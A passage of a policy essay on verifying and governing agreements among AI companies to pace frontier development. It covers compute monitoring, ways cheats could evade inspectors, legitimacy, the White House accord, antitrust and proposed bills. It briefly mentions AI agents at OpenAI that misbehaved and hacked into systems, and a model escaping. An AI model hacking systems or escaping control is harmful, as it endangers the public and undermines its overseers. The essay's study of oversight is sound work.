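Two more layers use separate devices, so that inspectors don't have to trust the chips. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Sensors measure things like power consumption. If a data centre's power use implies 100 units of computation but the declared jobs account for only 70, the owner has to explain the other 30. Inspectors would also re-run random pieces of a declared job to see whether they get roughly the same result.

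The remaining layers rely on people. Staff can report violations through a whistleblower programme or give themselves away in interviews, and intelligence agencies can spy. (A company that spied on a competitor would probably be breaking the law, so in an agreement between companies the spying would have to be left to governments.)

Several layers of verification are much harder to beat than one, because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three layers each have a 42% chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.58³, or about 20%. Three poor checks would therefore provide the 80% chance of detection assumed in the worked example. Evading one layer can also make another more likely to catch the cheat. For example, a state that wanted to sabotage the security features of its chips would need engineers to design the flaw and technicians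 to install it, and any of them might reveal the sabotage.

But the layers are not fully independent. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and spying all at once. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%, compared with about 11% for a team of 12. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these teams.

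A sensible cheat will also choose the deception least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, he will build a hidden one, and the chance of catching him will be 30%. Better monitoring of the known data centres would not raise that chance.

### How much of this is ready

Baker and colleagues think the staff-based layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, though they say it is unclear how effective these layers would be. They expect cheats could get around the chips and devices until research makes substantial progress. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they found $4.1 million in 2024 grants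 for research on one of the most prominent device proposals.

Harack and colleagues estimate that separate devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. New security features in chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. They judge that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, although elsewhere they say "a few years". They published this in July 2025, so even an immediate start would have meant waiting until mid-2030 on the five-year estimate. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 proposals, also co-wrote both 2025 reports, so the optimism shared by all three publications doesn't come from three separate groups.

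These estimates are a problem for supporters of verification. Amodei's fear in September 2026 concerned the next 6 to 12 months, and an agreement made that soon would have to depend mostly on evaluators, records and staff. Harack and colleagues consider staff-based checks too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, but they were thinking of hostile states. American companies should be easier to check, because their employees can resign and talk to journalists, and a court can order the companies to hand over documents.

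Checks also have to improve over time to stay as useful. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier ever faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's simulation, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, so more parties would be able to cheat. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They suggest using verification to monitor the newest capabilities while society prepares its defences, which suits pacing well because pacing only aims to gain time.

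### Checks that reveal too much

Even perfect technology would leave a problem that has defeated many arms control proposals. Coe and Vaynman note that arms races are expensive and that inspectors with enough access could catch any cheating at once, "so that there is no need for trust". They argue that countries still rarely agree to such inspections because an inspector who can see whether a country is cheating can usually see other things too.

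In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, and it needs more when the temptation to cheat is stronger. But openness also reveals the monitored state's weaknesses to its rival, and beyond some point the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, no deal is possible.

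Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. But a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused to let them in because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and it feared France would then stop believing in its promise of protection.

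Data centres, like battleships, are big and hard to hide. Their use is harder to check, as aircraft production was, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model. An inspector might need to see the developer's code, training data and experimental results to tell which they were doing, and these are the company's most valuable secrets. A rival could save months just by learning which of twenty training methods had worked, without stealing the model. A developer with enough chips could try a stolen method the next day, whereas a spy who has seen a missile factory still has to build one. A company that had fallen behind might also fear, as Britain did, that inspectors would find out.

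One way round this is to design checks that reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities any time and anywhere, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

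Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A developer's machines would produce short codes that commit it to particular code and data without revealing them. The developer would later submit the data itself to a neutral data centre, which both sides had helped to build and secure. The centre's computers would use the codes to check that nothing had changed, run the tests, and release only the results. If this worked, the rival would learn that the training run had obeyed the rules, but not how the developer had done it.

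Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of value except cheating, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitoring side would learn of any cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal. Such monitoring would help with the hardest case for personal relationships, in which a leader believes that one secret push could win a permanent lead. But nobody has yet built the neutral data centre, and developers would have to trust it with everything they know.

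### Trusting the verifier

Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the fair objection that verification only moves the problem, because everyone must then trust the verifier. A neutral inspector could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying, but each side may suspect that the inspector is biased or that the other side has infiltrated it. This suspicion was justified in Iraq, because the CIA had penetrated earlier United Nations inspection teams.

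The best reply is that distrustful parties can guard against each other. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers that run the tests, so it knows the results are genuine, while the inspected side controls what leaves the building, so it knows its secrets stay inside. Both can take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices to look for hidden functions. Each side has to believe that its own experts are competent, but not that the other side has good character. Small countries and the public can't make these checks themselves, so they would have to rely on the rivals' interest in exposing each other. In Yamagishi's terms, this is assurance rather than trust.

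Supporters of relationships also object that verification can't exist until someone trusts someone. They can point to Reagan and Gorbachev, but Coe and Vaynman give a less personal explanation of the 1987 treaty. In their account, the Americans found a less revealing way to inspect, and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The two accounts are compatible, since Gorbachev might have been slower to overrule his generals if he had thought Reagan was planning an attack.

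Some checks need very little trust to begin. The naval powers relied on their own spies, and satellites later helped make the first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles possible. A company can open itself to evaluators without waiting for others to act, as Anthropic did. Rivals can then add more demanding checks as the early ones succeed.

Personal relationships probably matter most when people are designing the checks. Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Elizabeth Barnes all worked at OpenAI when they contributed to the 2020 proposals. Clark then co-founded Anthropic, Askell joined him there, and Barnes founded METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. Their ability to work together helped in 2020, but an audit or a power meter would work just as well if their relationships had since ended.

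## The case for public authority over private arrangements

Suppose six AI companies could prove to one another that each was holding back its next model for six months. A hospital that had hoped to use the model to search for new drugs would have to wait, and so would its patients. Someone frightened by existing models might think the companies should wait at least two years. The companies would have decided without consulting any of them, and proof that they were keeping their promise wouldn't show that the decision was theirs to make.

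Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, raised this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), five days after Amodei's September essay appeared. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, and agrees with him that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

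Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. As Amodei pointed out, banks have supervisors working alongside their employees, but only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If the industry's funders matched the salary, the evaluator would depend on people with a stake in the company. Karpf also cites a critic who doubts METR's independence. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

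The Enron comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Karpf draws. American securities law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The problem was that Enron chose its auditor, Andersen, and paid it for consulting as well as for the audit. In 2002 Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Compulsory AI audits could fail in the same way if each developer picked and paid its own auditor.

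Karpf also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. Khan argues that the FTC could be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke promises about privacy. A developer that publicly promised to give evaluators access and then denied it might also face FTC action, though the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Such enforcement would give developers more reason to keep their promises, but it would not settle how fast the industry should go.

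David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, takes nearly the opposite view. When six companies signed a safety accord with the White House in September, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also presented working with AI companies as better than regulating them.

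There is a sensible argument for private arrangements. Developers know their models better than any official does and can act faster. If a model escapes on a Saturday night, an engineer can shut it down before a regulator hears of it. A company that accepts responsibility also can't excuse an accident by pointing out that it met the government's standard. And a company doesn't need anyone's permission to restrain only itself, so Anthropic was plainly entitled to adopt its 14-day wait.

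The argument is much weaker when one company's carelessness can hurt everyone else. Amodei made this point himself in November, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector could put the public at risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Karpf's earlier charge that Amodei wanted the industry trusted to regulate itself is now hard to sustain. There is better evidence for his other charge, that Amodei favours only the regulation that suits Anthropic, in a bill the company drafted in the autumn.

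### Four tests of legitimacy

People who call an arrangement illegitimate may be questioning who authorised the decision, who can hold the deciders to account, whether the people it affects can contest it, or whether its terms are public. The table compares, on these four points, three ways of reaching the same six-month delay.

| | Leaders' understanding | Voluntary audit | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
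| Who authorised it? | The leaders themselves | Each company, for itself | An elected legislature |
| Who can hold the deciders to account? | Their boards and investors | The same boards and investors, with better information | Voters and courts |
| Can those affected contest it? | No | Only if the company chooses to listen | Yes, through elections and lawsuits |
| Are the terms public? | Only if the leaders publish them | As far as the company allows | Yes |

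Boards and investors hold leaders to account mostly for financial results rather than safety. A board is more likely to dismiss a chief executive for losing money by slowing development than for failing to slow it enough. At Anthropic even this check is limited, because its planned share structure would give public shareholders almost no control.

An audit gives outsiders better information, but it doesn't change who chose the standard. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a standard that was far too low.

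A statute does best on all four tests, but only inside the country that passes it. An American law about the pace of AI would affect people in Lagos and London who can't vote for Congress, though they could at least read the law.

None of the tests measures whether a decision is wise. Three executives could privately agree on the right delay, and a legislature could pass a foolish law. In an emergency, most people would probably forgive a leader who acted first and explained afterwards. The case for public authority is much stronger when a policy will last and there is time to debate it.

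Elected politicians sometimes ask for private arrangements. The state lawmakers who called on frontier labs in September to agree on a framework for pacing gave the idea some democratic encouragement. But they left the terms to the companies, and nobody can be held accountable for the results through a statement on a website.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the name refers to AI in general, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI and chief executive Jensen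 Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Altman and Hassabis did not sign, so the accord depends on their companies' commitments rather than their personal ones. Microsoft and Amazon are not parties to it.

The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and auditing:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
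2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers could have helped at OpenAI in the summer, when the people handling a security problem didn't know how significant the agents' earlier misbehaviour was. Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. A team that reports to independent directors can take its warnings to them if executives won't listen.

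But nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company can go. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution normally has courts to enforce it. The accord created no new regulatory requirements and has no penalty or enforcer. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted questions about enforcement before the White House released the text. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

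The missing penalty matters because, as in the worked example, getting caught deters a developer only if it harms the developer. Without a penalty, even an 80% chance of detection produces an expected penalty of zero. A company might lose customers or investors over a damning audit, but only if they heard about it, and under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

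The government has since added deadlines. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In early December it agreed a timetable with the six companies, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

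Each company will therefore have an auditor up to a month before it must have any standards to audit against, and it will write the standards itself. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

The accord does well on publicity, since anyone can read the text in the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents. An elected president also signed it, which gives it more authority than executives could give themselves. On the other two tests it is little better than a voluntary audit. Someone who thought a company's standards were too weak would have nobody to appeal to.

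### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Competition lawyers tend to worry about regular meetings between rivals, and they would have good reason to worry if the companies agreed at one to all slow down.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations, and courts usually condemn it without asking whether it did any harm. They judge less familiar arrangements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an arrangement harms competition against how much it helps competition. A court could plausibly treat a pacing agreement either way. For a criminal violation, companies risk fines of $100 million or more and executives risk up to ten years in prison. Customers can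 also sue for three times their losses.

The law also covers agreements to slow down research. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

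The carmakers were holding back a safety technology, whereas AI developers would be holding back a dangerous one. That moral difference is important, but it may not help the developers much in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Karpf makes nearly the same point about AI companies, that even if they are right that racing is dangerous, the decision to stop competing doesn't belong to them.

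Each company can still slow down on its own, and it can lawfully copy a rival that does. OpenAI needed no agreement with Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators. A public offer to slow down if a rival does the same is legally riskier. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC treated his remarks as an invitation to collude, although the rival never accepted.

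Companies can usually share technical warnings with little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This probably helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum's members share vulnerabilities rather than training schedules. Future prices, release dates and plans for new computing power are much more sensitive, because rivals could use them to coordinate. A pacing agreement would depend on this sort of information.

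An independent evaluator could collect the information from every company and tell the others only whether each had complied. A check designed to protect trade secrets would therefore also reduce the antitrust risk from sharing information. It wouldn't make an unlawful agreement to slow down lawful. An agreement on safety standards ("no release until the model passes this test") would probably be easier to defend than one on timing ("no training before March"), especially if people without a commercial interest designed the test.

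The White House's encouragement is not enough protection against antitrust suits. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that officials who "winked at" the scheme could not give the companies immunity. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. His presence might make the government less likely to sue, but customers could still sue.

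Several things would change the position:

- Congress could exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law, perhaps on condition that a regulator approves each one.
- A regulator with the legal power to do so could order every developer to slow down. The companies would then be obeying the law, and would have no need to agree on anything.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, after finding a threat to national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies.
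- Companies could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer gives some comfort, but private plaintiffs can ignore it.

Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for a new law, so the companies that endorsed the July statement took little antitrust risk by asking the government to act. The accord included a suggestion that its measures might eventually become laws or regulations. Until they do, they are voluntary promises and don't change the companies' obligations under the Sherman Act.

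### Slow governments and informal power

The obvious reply to Karpf is that a legitimate decision may come too late, and that weak rules adopted in time may do more good than strong rules that miss their moment. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The accord's first deadlines, by contrast, fall three months after the signing.

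Public supervisors can also fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. They were the kind of government supervisors Karpf prefers to voluntary ones, with legal powers and no need to please the bank.

Governments can use their power informally too, and events in 2026 gave AI companies some reason to fear this. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that could give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6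 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

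The four tests are awkward for the government here. Voters had elected Trump, and Congress had given the Commerce Department power over exports. But Congress designed export controls to govern what goes abroad, and had not passed a law to license AI models. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the usual public consultation and from most ordinary court review, so Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since February, and an observer could reasonably suspect the order was a punishment. If it wasn't, an honest official had no published criteria with which to prove that, and so had much the same problem as a developer that is pacing but can't show it.

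Supporters of public authority can accept all of this, because their case depends on published rules and a right of appeal, which the June order lacked. They have not argued that officials are wiser or kinder than executives.

### What Congress might do

A company can ask for the same thing out of fear of arbitrary government or out of ordinary self-interest. On 16 October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. The draft would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

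Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would have given no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

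This is the best evidence for Karpf's view that Anthropic wants regulation on its own terms. In Hashim's partly sympathetic explanation, Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch that had targeted it. He also praises the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Critics could contest the draft only because someone had leaked it.

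The five principles that Amodei published on 30 November are considerably stronger. As Stanton summarises them, they are:

1. Risk assessments. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block both public releases and internal use, through a defined process that avoided "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
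3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give them roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait, for example, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Pacing. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Licensed testers and a government power to block models are both large changes from the October draft. But they are still only in an outline, which is easier to write than a bill. Anthropic will show how far it supports them by what its lobbyists back when lawmakers start bargaining over the details.

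Three serious bills were under consideration by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government can demand.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
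| Who tests models? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What must a model satisfy? | Government safety standards | A regulator, which must approve it before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Can the regulator limit the pace? | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing frontier models. The Center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Since a regulator would impose the limits on each company separately, rivals would not have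 to risk an antitrust case by agreeing on them.

The bill goes further than Amodei did in two ways. Its evaluators would work for the government, which answers Karpf's question about who pays them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. None of Amodei's five principles concerns liability, and this provision is much closer to what Khan wants.

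Lawmakers have also changed their minds about overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have overridden those laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, which the two backed in July, still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so states could go further if Congress passed weak rules.

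Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects vetoes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be more willing to cooperate now that they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and the other two bills have no formal Republican backers.

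Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures might come late because they would take 18 months to start. If it became law at the beginning of February 2027, they would take effect in August 2028, almost a year after the end of the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei in September 2026. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act became law, but would have to decide when to use them before most of the new testing system was in place.

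## How well people judge whom to trust, and what controls do to trust

Until a law like the SAFE AI Act takes effect, AI companies can rely only on what their leaders think of each other and on whatever checks they agree to. Supporters of relying on personal relationships believe that leaders can tell which rivals will keep their word. If they can't, their trust is a weak basis for an agreement. Some supporters also worry that verification could do harm, because demanding proof from a rival destroys the goodwill that made him willing to cooperate. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas for decades, mostly on students.

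### Trusting a stranger with ten dollars

The usual laboratory measure of trust is a game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two strangers each receive $10. The first can send any part of his money to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever he sends. The second then decides how much to send back.

Suppose the first player sends $5. The second player now has $25. If she returns $7.50, the first player ends up with $12.50 and she keeps $17.50, so both have gained. But she can also keep everything. The players never learn each other's names or play again, and the experimenters can't tell who sent what. A first player who expected her to be selfish would send nothing.

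Thirty of the 32 first players sent something, and the average was $5.16. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the experiment, 28 second players had partners who sent more than $1. Of these, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. First players lost about 50 cents on average.

That result has held up fairly well. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer's conclusion that "the return to trust is around zero". *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that students returned less than other people, which is mildly encouraging for trust in executives. Results vary a lot between experiments. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 84 replications, first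 players sent an average of 31% of their money in one study and 76% in another.

The game shows that people often trust strangers and that many strangers deserve it. It doesn't test how well people choose whom to trust, because the first players knew nothing about their partners.

### Spotting a liar

AI leaders who question a rival in person have to judge whether the rival is telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged, without lie detectors or training, whether somebody was lying. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

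Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival means to keep a promise to pace, and she sounds sincere when he asks her about it. On these figures, honest people sound sincere 61% of the time and liars 53% of the time, so his estimate should rise only to 0.6 × 0.61 / (0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.53), or about 63%. In the worked example with detection and a penalty, he needed to be about 83% sure. Getting there from 60% would take nine such conversations, each providing independent evidence. Nine conversations with the same rival wouldn't be independent, since someone who can fool him once can probably fool him again.

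Most things that should help people judge honesty make little difference. In 20 comparisons, experts such as police officers, judges and auditors did no better than other people who judged the same statements. People who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a sincere leader under pressure may look less honest too. Some earlier exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%, but it also made people more likely to believe what they heard.

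Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the speaker and judge already knew each other, so their averages don't directly apply to a 15-year friendship. But they report that long-term acquaintances also score within a few points of 50%. They suggest that the craftiest liars tell the truth about trivial matters and lie only when they have the most to gain. Nothing suggests that Hassabis is deceiving Amodei, but a rival who planned to cheat on one crucial training run could also have spent years honestly sharing safety ideas.

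People do catch lies in ordinary life, usually days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from what a third party tells them. Logs and whistleblowers could provide that kind of evidence about a training run.

### Why talking helps anyway

People are bad at spotting lies, but experiments on social dilemmas show that talking helps them cooperate even when promises are unenforceable. In a social dilemma, such as pacing, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points or more.

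Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements and found that communication increased cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. The effect was 1.21 for talking face to face and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who had talked face to face cooperated more than about 89% of those who hadn't communicated, compared with 68% for written messages. This supports the suggestion of the interviewer who asked Altman why he didn't get into a room with his rivals, since a meeting would probably do more than posts on social media. Talking also helped larger groups more than smaller ones, which is encouraging for an agreement that has to cover at least five or six companies.

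*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) examines why people cooperate more after talking. Talking may make people feel closer, lead them to make promises they don't like to break, or help them work out whether the other person is the cooperative type and act accordingly. Conversation raised cooperation by 56 percentage points in the experiment, and about 74% of that increase came from recognising the other person's type.

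This is the best experimental evidence that leaders can judge each other, but it seems to contradict the research on lies. This may be partly because lie-detection researchers tell everyone to lie, including people who hate lying. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that this removes a natural clue, since some people lie much more than others. A leader who has watched a rival for years might therefore judge the rival's character better than the 54% figure suggests.

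But chief executives raise money and recruit staff by being convincing, so a rival's apparent sincerity may be weaker evidence of trustworthiness than a student's. They also act for organisations, so a leader could judge a rival's character correctly and still be wrong about what the rival's board would allow. Balliet and Van Lange found that trust predicts cooperation more strongly between individuals than between groups.

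### How a contract can hide good character

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a problem that could easily arise in AI. In its hypothetical example, two competitors agree not to use a cheap manufacturing process that harms the environment. If they rely on each other's word, every year without cheating gives the two chief executives more reason to trust each other, but if they sign a contract, each may think that only the contract stops the other from cheating.

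The example illustrates an idea that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). Their participants played a trust game several times. Some could make binding contracts with their partner, while others could make only unenforceable promises. Then the experimenters took the contracts away. Trust fell among people who had used binding contracts, because they had attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract. People who had made unenforceable promises were more likely to attribute it to the partner.

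Checks can keep trust from growing even when nobody feels insulted by them. Suppose half of all leaders are trustworthy and always pace, while the other half pace 40% of the time when unchecked. A leader who sees an unchecked rival pace should raise his estimate that she is trustworthy from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. If a perfect check makes everybody pace, he learns nothing from seeing her pace and should stay at 50%.

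This drawback of verification matters mainly if the checks later disappear. If an agreement's evaluators leave after a year, the companies could be worse off than if they had spent that year learning about each other. Companies that expect the checks to continue don't need to know each other's characters so well.

The comparison also assumes that each leader can see what the other does even when there are no checks. The manufacturers might notice a sudden fall in a rival's costs, or pollution in the river. AI training runs are hidden, so a year without any sign of cheating does very little to build the trust between AI leaders that a contract might prevent.

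### When checks make people behave worse

Controls can also change how people behave while the controls are in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one player, the agent, an endowment that he could share with another, the principal. In the version that later researchers first tried to replicate, the agent had 120 units, and the principal received two units for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent chose an amount, the principal could force him to give at least 10 units or set no minimum.

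Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. Many of those who reacted badly said they took control as a sign of distrust. In *Distrust* (2004), an earlier version of the work, Falk and Kosfeld report that most principals left the agent free, and that these principals did better on average than those who used control.

Whether control benefits the principal depends on the mix of agents. Suppose one agent would freely give 30 units but gives only 15 when the principal requires at least 10. Each unit given is worth two to the principal, who therefore loses 30 by imposing control. If another agent would have given nothing, the principal gains 20 from the same requirement. In a mix of these two types, control benefits the principal on average if fewer than 40% of agents are like the first.

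Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to seriously undermine its benefits. People seem to react to control as the original experiment found, but the reaction seems to matter less than that experiment suggested.

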